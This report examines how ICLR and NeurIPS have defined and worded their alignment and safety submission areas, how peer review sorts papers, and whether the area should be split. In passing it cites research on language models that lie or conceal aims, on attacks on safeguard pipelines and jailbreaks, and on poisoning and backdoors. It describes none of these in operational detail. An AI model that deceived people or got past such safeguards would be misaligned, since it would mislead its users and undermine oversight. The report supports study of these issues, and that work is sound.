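# Alignment and safety as primary submission areas at ICLR and NeurIPS

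## What a primary area is and who uses it

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) are two of the largest conferences in machine learning. Machine learning researchers publish most of their important work at conferences rather than in journals. A conference paper is a full, peer-reviewed article of nine or ten pages, and hiring and tenure committees treat an acceptance much as those in other sciences treat an article in a good journal. ICLR first met in 2013 and is now, according to its website, a five-day event of talks and poster sessions, with workshops on the last two days. NeurIPS is older, and its fortieth meeting opens in Sydney on December 6, 2026, with official satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). Its call for papers, listed on MyHuiban's *Conference Information*, opens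 by inviting work in fields from deep learning and statistics to neuroscience and the social sciences.

Authors submit papers to ICLR and NeurIPS through OpenReview, a website the conferences also use to assign reviewers and store reviews. The submission form requires authors to choose one subject heading, called the primary area, from a fixed list. Most headings name a method or an application, such as reinforcement learning, optimization or applications to the physical sciences. ICLR also has a single heading for alignment, fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations, which this report calls its alignment and safety area. NeurIPS has changed the wording of the headings that cover safety from year to year.

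Authors fill in the primary area field to show what their paper is mainly about. The program chairs, who run a conference's review process and take final responsibility for its decisions, can use it to send the paper to people who know the subject. Once the papers are public, outsiders use it to measure how much work a subject attracts.

### How many papers there are to sort

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The 2025 figure counts only valid submissions to the main program. That year the main program had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs (ACs) and 199 senior area chairs (SACs). Each AC oversees the reviews of a batch of papers and recommends acceptance or rejection, and each SAC oversees a group of ACs and helps keep their decisions consistent. On average, each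 AC had about 13 papers and each SAC had about 8 ACs, or more than a hundred papers. A NeurIPS fact sheet for the same year lists more people (21,921 reviewers, 1,985 ACs and 240 SACs), probably because it includes the committees of the smaller tracks.

ICLR has grown faster, from 7,304 submissions in 2024 to 11,672 in 2025 and 19,814 in 2026, according to Paper Copilot, an unofficial site that compiles statistics from OpenReview. In its retrospective on 2026, ICLR reports 19,525 submissions, leaving out those that were invalid or broke the format rules. It also reports 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, a little over four per reviewer. Authors withdrew about a quarter of the papers before any decision.

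The 60,000 figure for ICLR 2027 submissions is informal. It comes from a personal post on October 8, 2026 (Hiemstra, 2026), with a screenshot in which Denny Zhou wrote that ICLR had received more papers than in all its previous years combined. A table in the screenshot ends at 55,972, which looks like the total for 2013 to 2026, so the two claims are consistent. If they are right, submissions tripled in a year.

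In a post on submission policies, the ICLR 2027 program chairs describe a field with many more newcomers than experts, which may not have enough qualified people to review everything researchers want to publish. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR therefore caps each author at 20 papers and allows each author only one paper that has no author qualified to review.

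Expertise is also unevenly spread over subjects. The NeurIPS chairs observed that even experienced reviewers may struggle with a new topic because the community of experts is still forming. That applies to a good deal of alignment research, much of which concerns language models that did not exist a few years ago. A program chair with 20,000 papers cannot read them all to match them with reviewers, so the first rough sorting has to rely on some kind of label.

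### One paper from abstract to decision

To submit a paper to ICLR 2027 on training language models not to deceive their users, researchers had to enter an abstract on OpenReview by September 18, 2026 and the paper itself by September 25, according to ICLR's call for papers. The abstract is due first because, as ICLR warns in its author guidelines, reviewers bid on papers before the full texts arrive. In a bid, a reviewer says whether they want to handle a submission. The researchers were probably also signing up as reviewers at about the same time, because ICLR requires at least one author of every submission to review three or more papers, unless nobody on the team has published at a recognized venue.

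Under ICLR's 2026 procedure for SACs, software then assigns the paper three reviewers. The AC may replace up to two of them and must add a fourth by hand. Neither the AC nor the reviewers can see who wrote the paper, and the authors cannot see who is reviewing it. Reviewers had three weeks in 2026. If a review is late or not detailed enough, the AC follows up with the reviewer or finds an emergency replacement. The SAC, who oversees about 15 ACs, steps in if an AC does not respond.

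ICLR scheduled the release of the 2027 reviews for November 5. The reviews are anonymous but public, and anyone with an OpenReview login can comment on the paper under their own name. For two weeks the authors could respond and upload revised versions. Since November 19 the discussion has been private, between the reviewers and the area chair. The area chair uses it to write a short meta-review, which weighs the reviews against the authors' response and recommends acceptance or rejection. The senior area chair compares the meta-reviews from all their area chairs to check that similar papers would get similar recommendations, which conference organizers call calibration. They take borderline cases to the program chairs, along with any in which the area chair disagreed with the reviewers. Decisions are due on December 16. The paper then stays online with its authors' names, whether or not it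 is accepted.

During the ICLR 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview to collect the identities of authors, reviewers and ACs, and released them. The program chairs froze the discussion, reset all scores to what they were before the authors responded, and assigned each paper a new AC. Comparisons between areas that use ICLR 2026 data therefore rely on decisions the new ACs made in unusual conditions.

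NeurIPS follows the same steps, with submission in May and decisions in September. In 2026 it began a pilot in which the AC writes a first meta-review before the authors respond (*Refining the Review Cycle*, NeurIPS, 2026). Under the main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), the AC should use this meta-review to warn the authors that the paper is likely to be rejected, list the questions on which acceptance depends, or, in a few cases, tell them that only minor points remain. Authors reply in text and may not upload a revised paper.

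NeurIPS reviewers give each paper an overall score from 1 to 6 and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A confidence of 1 means the review is an educated guess, for instance because the submission is outside the reviewer's area. Each senior area chair works with about ten area chairs, and NeurIPS tries to give each area chair papers from a single subject area. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but rejected papers become public only if their authors agree. Outsiders can therefore look up the primary area of mainly accepted papers at NeurIPS, compared with nearly every submission at ICLR.

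### Keywords, tracks and workshops

Newcomers easily confuse the primary area with a paper's other labels, of which keywords are the most similar. Authors write their own keywords and can give several, so keywords describe a paper in more detail than a single area can. They work poorly for sorting papers because authors choose different terms for the same subject. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 1,053 papers under the keyword "Large Language Models", about 5% of submissions. The number of papers on such models must be far higher, since other authors will have typed "LLM" or the name of a particular technique. A fixed list of areas avoids this problem but forces a paper with two subjects into one of them.

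In 2026 NeurIPS also asked authors to choose a contribution type: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results. The type describes the kind of advance a paper makes, and reviewers adjust their criteria to it. A proof about the limits of alignment training and a failed attempt to reproduce an alignment result could have the same primary area but different contribution types.

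A track is a larger division than a primary area, with its own chairs, committee and criteria. NeurIPS 2025 had a main track, a datasets and benchmarks track, and a new track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. NeurIPS (2025) reports that the position paper track received nearly 700 submissions, of which 496 remained after withdrawals and a first screening, and that the chairs selected 40. The datasets track is now called Evaluations and Datasets, and it follows the main track's timeline and overall process. Authors may not submit the same paper to both. ICLR lists "datasets and benchmarks" as a topic in its call for papers, so a researcher submitting a new test for dangerous behavior in language models has to choose a track at NeurIPS but only a topic at ICLR.

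Workshops are smaller meetings on a single theme, held alongside the conference. Organizers propose them to the conference and, if accepted, usually issue their own calls for papers. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 477 workshop proposals for 2026 and spread the workshops over its three sites. Most workshops do not publish proceedings, and both conferences allow submissions that have already appeared at a workshop without proceedings. A paper at a NeurIPS workshop on AI safety has not gone through the main track's review and has no main-track primary area.

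### The list in the call and the list on the form

Conferences publish their subjects in two lists. The call list is the list of topics in the public call for papers, and it shows researchers what kinds of work are welcome. ICLR's 2027 call list has 20 topics and is described as "non-exhaustive", so papers on other topics can still be submitted. The form list is the set of primary areas on the OpenReview submission form. Authors must choose one of these areas for each paper, even if none fits well. The two lists can differ in length and wording. For example, the word "alignment" does not appear in ICLR's 2027 call list. The form list matters more for what happens to a paper, because the chairs see the area the author chose from it.

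### Alignment, safety, fairness, privacy and interpretability

Machine learning researchers use the terms "alignment" and "safety" somewhat loosely. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend or, more ambitiously, to act in keeping with human values. Much of the work consists of training language models on people's judgements of their answers, but researchers also study whether a model could acquire aims of its own and conceal them.

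Safety means preventing AI systems from doing harm, whether through accident, misuse or misalignment. Most researchers would count alignment as part of it, along with work such as defending models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

Fairness concerns whether a system treats people or groups equitably, for instance whether a model that screens loan applications makes more mistakes about women than about men. Privacy research tries to stop models and datasets from exposing information about individuals. One standard method adds random noise during training so that no single person's record can noticeably change the result.

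Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, often by examining what its internal components represent. Some researchers do it for safety, and others do it out of scientific curiosity or to improve performance. ICLR's call for papers lists the interpretation of learned representations as a separate topic.

Safety, fairness and privacy are also grounds for ethics review at NeurIPS, which is separate from a paper's primary area. Reviewers can flag a paper under headings such as "Safety and security" or "Discrimination, bias, and unfairness" if the research itself might do harm, whatever its subject. They can flag a paper on protein design for safety because someone might misuse the method, but they won't necessarily flag a paper just because it is in a safety area.

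## How ICLR and NeurIPS have worded their safety areas

NeurIPS has had a heading that covers safety since at least 2020, and ICLR since at least 2023. For most of that time, both conferences have treated safety as one example of the social side of machine learning. The word "alignment" appeared later on ICLR's submission form, but not in its calls for papers from 2023 to 2027.

The table gives the wording for each year. ICLR takes submissions the year before it meets, so its 2026 form dates from September 2025, a few months after the NeurIPS 2025 deadline. "Unconfirmed" means that evidence is missing for that year, and the conference may still have had such an area.

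| Conference | Call list | Form list |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2020–2022 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| ICLR 2023 | "societal considerations of representation learning including fairness, safety, privacy, and interpretability, and explainability" | Unconfirmed |
| ICLR 2024 | "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" | Same as the call |
| ICLR 2025 | Same as 2024 | Unconfirmed, but probably the 2026 wording |
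| ICLR 2026 | Same as 2024 | "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations" |
| ICLR 2027 | Same as 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| NeurIPS 2020 | "Social Aspects of ML: AI Safety; Fairness and Accountability; Privacy" | "Social Aspects of Machine Learning". Sub-areas: "AI Safety"; "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency"; "Privacy, Anonymity, and Security" |
| NeurIPS 2021 | "Social Aspects of Machine Learning". Examples: AI safety, fairness, privacy, interpretability (second-hand) | Unconfirmed |
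| NeurIPS 2022 | "Social Aspects of Machine Learning". Examples: AI safety, fairness, privacy, interpretability, human-AI interaction, ethics | Unconfirmed |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| NeurIPS 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| NeurIPS 2025 | "Social and economic aspects of machine learning". Examples: fairness, interpretability, human-AI interaction, privacy, safety, strategic behavior | Unconfirmed |
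| NeurIPS 2026 | "Socio-technical aspects of AI"; "Human interaction in AI systems" | Unconfirmed |

### NeurIPS from 2020 to 2022

In 2020, the NeurIPS submission form listed AI safety as a separate entry. The full list, which NeurIPS published that year, had ten broad areas, each divided into narrower ones. "Algorithms" had about 40 subareas, from active learning to unsupervised learning. AI safety was the first of three under the last area, "Social Aspects of Machine Learning". Authors had to choose one primary area and could add several secondary ones. Someone who had trained a robot to avoid dangerous actions while learning could presumably have chosen AI safety as the primary area and reinforcement learning as a secondary one. Authors made these choices in CMT, a Microsoft submission system that NeurIPS used before it moved to OpenReview in 2021.

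NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* for 2020 contains a shortened version of the same tree and links to the full version used on the form. The two lists differ in places. For example, the call lists fairness under both "Social Aspects of ML" and "Applications", next to computer vision and robotics, while the form lists it only under the social heading.

The 2020 list also showed authors what was in scope for NeurIPS. According to the call, the chairs might reject papers outside that scope without review. The list explicitly included AI safety, so safety researchers could tell that their work was eligible. Later calls are looser. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* for 2022 invites papers on topics "including but not limited to" those in its list, and welcomes interdisciplinary work that doesn't fit the existing categories.

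The 2022 call has a flat list of 11 topics, most of them followed by a few examples in brackets. "AI safety" is the first of six examples under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", which also include interpretability, fairness and privacy. On the 2020 form, the nearest entries to interpretability were "Analysis and Understanding of Deep Networks" and "Visualization or Exposition Techniques for Deep Networks", both under deep learning. By 2022 NeurIPS was presenting the study of how models work as a social topic.

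That change may have come in 2021. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), which compares AI ethics in China and the EU, lists ethics topics at AI conferences, and its entry for NeurIPS 2021 already has interpretability among the examples. But it gives the same wording for 2020, which doesn't match the call NeurIPS published that year, so the 2021 entry may also be wrong. The 2021 wording is still plausible, since it is the 2022 wording without the last two examples.

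### NeurIPS in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the heading had become "Social and economic aspects of machine learning", a change that could date from 2023, 2024 or 2025. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* no longer lists ethics among the examples and now includes "strategic behavior". In machine learning this usually refers to people or programs that adapt to a system to get a better result from it, such as loan applicants who change their answers to suit the model that screens them. "AI safety" had become "safety" and had moved from first to fifth in the list, though nothing indicates that the examples are in order of importance.

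Two other entries in the same call could attract safety papers. The deep learning entry gives as examples LLMs and foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. The "Evaluation" entry, which was absent in 2022, covers methodology and the validity of tests. A researcher with a new way to test a language model for deception could therefore have chosen the entry that named safety or either of these two.

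NeurIPS rewrote the whole list in 2026. Its *Call For Papers 2026* has 21 topics, up from 12. Computer vision, language models and robotics now have separate entries, and several topics, including the physical sciences, health and biotechnology, and sustainability, replace the single topic for the sciences. NeurIPS also replaced the social and economic heading with "Human interaction in AI systems", which had been an example under that heading, and "Socio-technical aspects of AI". Researchers use "socio-technical" for questions about a technology together with the people and institutions around it, such as how a hospital's staff respond to a diagnostic model's advice.

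The NeurIPS 2026 topic list mentions neither safety nor alignment. NeurIPS also dropped most other specific subjects, including fairness, privacy, interpretability, Gaussian processes, brain-computer interfaces and algorithmic game theory, so the change doesn't look like a demotion of safety in particular. It removed the bracketed examples from every topic, and only the entry for general machine learning still has a description. Safety papers remain eligible because the call keeps the open-ended invitation of earlier years.

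The rewording leaves some safety researchers without an obvious area to submit to. A study of how companies report accidents with AI is clearly socio-technical, but a method for detecting hidden aims from a language model's internal activity fits that label poorly because it involves no people or institutions. Researchers with such a method might instead choose "Language and multimodal language models" or "Deep learning". In 2025, many of them would have chosen the area with "safety" in brackets. The choice also matters more now that NeurIPS tries to group each area chair's papers by subject.

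The submission form may give more detail than the call, as it did in 2020. Sub-areas under "Socio-technical aspects of AI" could name safety or alignment explicitly, but we have not confirmed whether the 2026 form has any. NeurIPS may also have had a separate area for safety in machine learning in 2023 or 2024, which would have made safety more prominent on the form than the calls before and after suggest. Without the form lists for those years, the calls are not enough to conclude that safety gained or lost standing at NeurIPS between 2020 and 2026.

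### ICLR's call for papers

ICLR's call has changed much less. Its *2023 Call For Papers* lists 15 topics, many of them phrased in terms of representation learning, the subject in the conference's name. Representation learning means getting a model to find useful ways of describing its data, instead of having people design the descriptions by hand. The safety topic is phrased this way too, as "societal considerations of representation learning", with fairness, safety, privacy, interpretability and explainability as examples. Interpretability researchers could also choose "visualization or interpretation of learned representations", a separate topic.

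For 2024, ICLR expanded the list to 20 topics, adding generative models, causal reasoning, and datasets and benchmarks, among others. Its *2024 Call For Papers* shortens the societal topic to "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". ICLR seems to have revised the wording in stages. An announcement of the 2024 conference on the IEEE Information Theory Society's website drops "of representation learning" and "explainability" from the societal topic but keeps interpretability. The announcement also includes topics from the 2023 list that are missing from the 2024 call, such as hierarchical models, so it is probably a copy of an earlier draft. After ICLR removed interpretability from the societal topic, only the topic on learned representations still covered it.

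ICLR's list of topics has barely changed since 2024. The safety topic is worded identically in the calls for papers for 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2027. The only change to the list was that ICLR removed "sparse coding" from the topic "metric learning, kernel learning, and sparse coding" in 2026 and restored it in 2027. None of the four lists has a topic for language models or foundation models, although these have become one of the main subjects of the conference, so the call is poor evidence of how ICLR classifies papers today.

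### When "alignment" reached ICLR's form

In 2024 the areas on ICLR's submission form still matched those in its call for papers. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of how much ChatGPT contributed to peer reviews, breaks down its ICLR 2024 results by the primary area that authors chose. One of these areas is "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy". It and ten others in the breakdown match the call except in capitalization.

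Two years later, the areas on the submission form no longer matched those in the call for papers. OpenReview's records of ICLR 2026 submissions, which authors entered in September 2025, list the area "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". They also list "foundation or frontier models, including LLMs", which has no counterpart in the call. Frontier models are the most capable ones available at a given time.

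The addition of "alignment" was one of several edits that ICLR made to the form but not to the call. The call lists "representation learning for computer vision, audio, language, and other modalities", while the form lists "applications to" the same modalities. On the form, "general machine learning" became "other topics in machine learning", and the infrastructure area now mentions systems. Other headings, such as optimization, generative models, and datasets and benchmarks, are the same in both lists.

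ICLR most likely made these edits in September 2024, when it opened its submission site for the 2025 conference. The ICLR 2025 records already include the area for foundation or frontier models, with the same wording as in 2026, and authors chose from 21 areas in both years. If ICLR revised the form once and then reused it, it added "alignment" at the same time. ICLR could instead have added foundation models in 2025 and changed the safety heading a year later, but that would have required a second revision that left the number of areas unchanged. The interpretability heading may also have changed in 2025, though neither the date nor the exact wording is confirmed.

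The new safety heading also differs from the old one in structure. In the call, the word "including" makes fairness, safety and privacy examples of societal considerations. Read strictly, a safety paper belongs there only if it concerns society. The form lists five subjects side by side, with alignment first and societal considerations last, so a paper on why a training method makes models flatter their users fits this heading without any claim about social effects. Of the wordings in the table, only the form's does not present safety as part of a social topic.

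An author who searched the 2026 call for "alignment" would have found nothing, and might have settled on reinforcement learning or general machine learning before opening the form. The mismatch between the call and the form probably did little harm, because authors cannot submit without seeing the form's list. It is more likely to mislead people who study the conference from outside. Someone who compared the 2024 and 2027 calls would conclude that ICLR had not changed its safety heading in three years, when it had added a subject to it.

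For 2027, only the wording of the call is certain. ICLR could have kept the 2026 form, revised it again or made it match the call again. The return of "sparse coding" suggests that whoever prepared the 2027 call started from the 2024 or 2025 list. This is weak evidence about the form, because the form differed from the call in 2026.

### The chairs' reasons

The program chairs gave no reason for any of these changes in the calls for papers, though they used the calls to announce and explain other changes. The NeurIPS 2020 call lists what it describes as significant changes to reviewing, including early rejections to cope with growing numbers and a compulsory broader impact statement for each paper, which the chairs wanted for the sake of "a balanced perspective". The ICLR 2025 call marks its page limits and reviewing requirement as new. The ICLR 2027 call highlights new policies on co-authorship,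 reviewing and the use of AI, and includes separate notes for first-time and veteran submitters.

NeurIPS stated on its 2020 list that areas help the program chairs find the most appropriate reviewers for each submission. In its 2022, 2025 and 2026 calls, it also welcomed papers that fit no existing category, on the grounds that machine learning is a rapidly evolving field. ICLR did not say in its calls that it added "alignment" because it was receiving more papers on the subject, and NeurIPS did not say in its calls that it adopted "socio-technical" to take in a wider range of work, though either could be true.

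## What kinds of paper share the area, and whether they should

Very different papers fit ICLR's alignment and safety area, such as a proof that a training method protects medical records and an experiment on whether language models lie. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of the area by subject, but its heading and the papers at ICLR and a similar venue give a fair idea of the range.

### Ten kinds of paper

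The table lists ten kinds of work that fit the heading, with a paper for each. The ICLR examples come from papers.cool's *ICLR.2026* (2026), a list of 5,357 accepted papers with their abstracts. The list does not show primary areas, so these papers match the heading by subject but may have been submitted under another area. The other examples come from a conference run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which has a separate track for AI alignment and prints that track's papers together. Most are in the 2026 volume (AAAI (2026)), and one is in the previous year's volume (AAAI (2025)).

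In unlearning, researchers try to make a trained model forget particular data without retraining it from scratch. In federated learning, several organizations train a model together without pooling their data. In split learning, they also divide up the model itself. Data poisoning means corrupting training data to plant a fault in a model. Watermarking means hiding a signal in a model's output so people can trace where it came from.

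| Kind of paper | Example | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | *P-GenRM* (ICLR 2026) | Higher benchmark scores, or judges who prefer the new model's answers |
| Resistance to misuse | *STACK: Adversarial Attacks on LLM Safeguard Pipelines* (AAAI 2026) | Share of attacks that succeed |
| Deception and oversight | *LieCraft* (AAAI 2026) | Models' behavior in staged situations that reward lying |
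| Unlearning | *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (AAAI 2026) | Comparison with a model that never saw the data |
| Differential privacy | *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026) | A proof, sometimes checked with attacks |
| Federated and split learning | *IBAS: Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks in Split Learning* (AAAI 2025) | Accuracy, communication cost, resistance to dishonest participants |
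| Data poisoning | *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (AAAI 2026) | How little data an attacker has to change |
| Group fairness | *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups* (AAAI 2026) | Differences in errors or treatment between groups |
| Watermarking | *ARGH-Mark* (AAAI 2026) | Rate of false alarms, and whether the mark survives editing |
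| Social impact | *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (AAAI 2026) | Case studies, surveys, legal and policy argument |

The standards of evidence differ most between privacy and the rest. Researchers in differential privacy, the noise-adding method mentioned earlier, start from a formal definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

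Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn from the finished model about whether a particular person's record was in the data. The guarantee covers every possible attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A reviewer therefore has to check the proof and the accounting of ε, which most people who work on language models aren't trained to do.

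Even here, a proof may not settle how much risk remains in practice. In the ICLR paper in the table, Bartłomiej Marek and colleagues adapted language models to new data with differential privacy and then attacked them. One attack guessed whether a given record had been in the new data, and another tried to extract strings the researchers had planted. With the same theoretical guarantee, the practical risk was higher when the new data resembled the model's original training data, even if the two sets did not overlap.

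Researchers who train models on preferences rarely prove theorems. *P-GenRM*, by Pinyi Zhang and colleagues, is a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that training can favor the better ones. It adapts its scoring to each user and relies on similar users when it has little feedback from that person. The team reports an average improvement of about 2.3% on benchmarks for personalized reward models, and a further gain of about 3% from extra computation when the model is in use. A reviewer of such a paper has to judge whether the gains exceed random variation and whether the benchmarks reflect real users.

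Some alignment questions have no agreed right answer. *EigenBench*, another ICLR 2026 paper, by Jonathn Chang and colleagues, measures how well language models follow a written constitution that describes a set of values. The models judge each other's answers across many scenarios, and the method combines the judgements into a score for each model. A reviewer mainly has to decide whether the models' judgements of each other's answers are a sound measure.

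In research on misuse, one successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but a defense has to hold up against attackers who know how it works. In fairness research, reviewers can accept every number in a paper and still object to its definition of fairness, because several reasonable definitions conflict when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs.

### How to audit the area

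Anyone with an OpenReview login and enough time could find out what kinds of paper are in the area. ICLR leaves rejected papers online, so an auditor can collect every submission whose authors chose the area in a given year. The auditor first has to decide whether to include withdrawn papers. Including them better reflects what researchers are working on, while excluding them better reflects what chairs had to decide on.

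A random sample of 200 papers is enough to estimate the shares of large subjects. If 30% of the sample is on preference training, the true share is probably within about 6 percentage points of that. But a subject that makes up 1% of the area has a 13% chance of not appearing in the sample at all, so an auditor who cares about rare subjects such as watermarking or federated learning needs a larger sample.

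The next step is to write coding rules for labeling the papers. Each paper should get one main label, so that the shares add up to 100%, and as many secondary labels as it needs. The rules have to settle ambiguous cases in advance. For example, the label-flipping paper in the table is about poisoning, but the poisoned data are preferences used for alignment. One workable rule is to base the main label on the failure or goal that the main experiment measures. Under that rule, the paper's main label is poisoning, and preference training is a secondary label. The auditor should try the rules on about 30 papers, revise them, and then start labeling other papers.

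Searching titles for keywords is not a reliable way to count papers by topic. Four papers in AAAI's 2026 alignment volume have "bias" or "biases" in their titles. Three are about social bias in models. The fourth, *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, is about supervising AI systems, but a count of fairness papers based on these words would include it.

Two people should then label the sample independently, without looking at review scores or decisions. The share of papers on which they agree can flatter them. Suppose each coder labels 10% of the papers as being about deception, and they agree on 90% of all papers. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on 82%, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

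κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In this example κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, which most researchers would call moderate at best. The auditor should report kappa for each label, calculated before the coders discuss their disagreements. A low value is also evidence about the area itself, because if two careful readers with written rules can't separate deception from misuse, authors filling in a form won't be able to either.

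A language model could label every paper in the area in an afternoon. The auditor would still need the two people's labels on a sample to know how far to trust the result.

### What AI ethics and AI safety have in common

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) did something similar on a larger scale, for research fields instead of a conference area. They asked whether researchers in AI ethics and AI safety, both of which ICLR's heading covers, study the same problems.

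They collected 3,550 papers, up to July 9, 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers are the proceedings since 2018 of AIES and FAccT, the two main conferences on the subject. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the safety papers from an earlier survey (383) and from the publications of 35 safety organizations and some individual researchers (1,397).

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worked from titles and abstracts. They first used software to find words and topics that often occur together, then drew up detailed lists of risks and remedies over three rounds. The list of risks has 60 entries for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then gave each paper up to three labels, first from its own field's lists and then from both fields' lists combined. They counted it as a sign of overlap when an ethics paper received a safety label from the combined lists. The coder labeled the papers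 in random order and saw the categories in a different order each time, which reduces some kinds of bias. But because only one person labeled the papers, nobody can tell how far another reader would have agreed.

They highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields address:

- a lack of interpretability
- badly specified systems
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- opaque training data
- changes between training data and real-world data
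- malicious use

Among the remedies, they found the most striking overlap in work on learning human values and preferences. Both fields also have papers on unlearning, differential privacy and federated learning, which gives some support for including privacy under the same heading.

The two fields often study the same thing for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Only ethics researchers pay much attention to AI that manages workers, or to whether people can contest an automated decision. Safety researchers are nearly alone in studying outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals, and models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers also often involve the people affected by a system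 in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the papers by year, using software that turns each abstract into numbers representing its meaning. Safety and ethics papers have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. The researchers caution that AI writing tools may have contributed by making all abstracts sound the same.

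The study is good evidence that the subjects in ICLR's heading share problems, but weaker evidence about the papers ICLR receives. FAccT attracts lawyers and social scientists, while the study's safety half comes largely from technical organizations, so some of the differences are between types of institution. A fairness researcher who submits to ICLR is probably more technical than the average FAccT author, and closer in method to the alignment researchers in the same area. The study also doesn't show whether researchers who share a concern, such as opaque models, have the expertise to review each other's papers.

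### One area or several

The intellectual case for a single area is that its subjects affect one another. Training a model to be safe can change how it treats different groups. In a paper in AAAI's 2026 volume, Dalia Ali and colleagues study trade-offs between safety and inclusivity in alignment. If ICLR had separate areas for alignment and fairness, they would have to submit such a paper under a label that covered only half of its subject. However, a shared heading does little by itself to bring people together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that share a venue but talk past each other. An area in which fairness reviewers handle only fairness papers would fit that description.

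A broad area also gives the chairs enough papers and reviewers to work with. A narrow one might not have enough papers for even one senior area chair's group. But ICLR's areas averaged about 940 submissions each in 2026, so at its present size this is an argument only against very fine divisions. Alignment could almost certainly fill an area of its own, though watermarking might not.

Supporters of a single area can also argue that it avoids disputes about where a paper belongs. If alignment and security were separate areas, authors would have trouble placing a paper on poisoned preference data, and every new area creates more such cases. This is a real problem, but authors already have to decide between this area and the one for foundation models, and many safety papers go elsewhere.

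The main argument for splitting the area is that its papers require different expertise. Someone who can verify a privacy proof may not know whether a jailbreak test is demanding enough. This is more of a problem for area chairs, who weigh the reviews, than for reviewers, whom ICLR can choose paper by paper. A chair with a dozen papers from across the area will lack expertise in the subjects of several.

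Differences in standards are an even bigger problem for senior area chairs, who have no obvious way to compare a 2% gain on a benchmark with a theorem or a policy proposal. Other areas have this difficulty too. Reinforcement learning includes both mathematical proofs and robot experiments, and nobody treats that as a reason to split it up. NeurIPS partly addresses the problem through its contribution types.

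Finally, large topics may crowd out small ones. If most papers in the area are about language models, the chairs may recruit mostly language model researchers, and fairness specialists may take their work to FAccT instead. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happens. Repeated audits could show whether fairness's share of the area is shrinking, but not whether its researchers left because of the heading. A small topic would be easier to find if it had its own area, but that area would be easier to abolish in a year with few submissions.

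On balance, splitting the area into safety and ethics looks like a poor choice. It would divide work on human values and preferences, where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the two fields closest. There is a better case for a separate privacy area, because privacy's formal definitions require special training and make it fairly clear which papers belong. Papers on unlearning would still be hard to place.

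### Separate areas at AAAI and ACL

AAAI has had a special track on AI alignment since at least its 2025 conference. The call for that conference lists eight topics, including scalable oversight (supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors), interpretability, governance and superintelligence. It also mentions "SRRAI", which is probably left over from an earlier track on safe, robust and responsible AI. The call for the 2026 conference (AAAI (2025)) lists the same eight topics.

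Authors have to choose between this track and the main one, and AAAI does not move papers between them. In return, reviewers apply criteria written for alignment. They judge whether a paper addresses a central problem in building safe AI aligned with human values, and whether it engages with earlier alignment research. The chairs of a mixed area couldn't reasonably apply these criteria to a paper on federated learning.

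The call for the 2027 conference is more detailed (AAAI (2026)). It has ten topics, and authors choose from 22 keywords, up from 12. "Recursive Self-Improvement" has replaced "Superintelligence", and there are new keywords for prompt injection, manipulation and sycophancy, and the validity of evaluations. Under a fifth criterion, papers get credit for datasets, measurements and tools. The organizers of a dedicated track can evidently update it as the field changes, whereas ICLR has not changed the safety topic in its call since 2024.

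AAAI published 66 papers in the track's 2025 volume and 106 in the 2026 one, an increase of about 60%. Over the same period, the number of papers under review in the main track nearly doubled, to roughly 23,000 (AAAI, 2026). These figures don't show that alignment is falling behind, because the first pair counts published papers and the second counts papers under review. But the track has run with a tiny fraction of the conference's papers, which weakens the argument that ICLR needs a broad area to attract enough papers.

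Judging by its paper titles, though, AAAI's alignment track also attracts work that doesn't obviously belong, despite its narrower heading. AAAI handles philosophy and ethics in a separate part of its main track and has another special track for social impact, and neither fairness nor privacy is among the alignment keywords. Yet the 2026 alignment volume contains papers on stigmatized groups, the privacy risks of unlearning, and watermarking. It also contains a benchmark for Chinese essay writing, a method for diagnosing melanoma, and a measure of 3D shape realism with "alignment" in its name.

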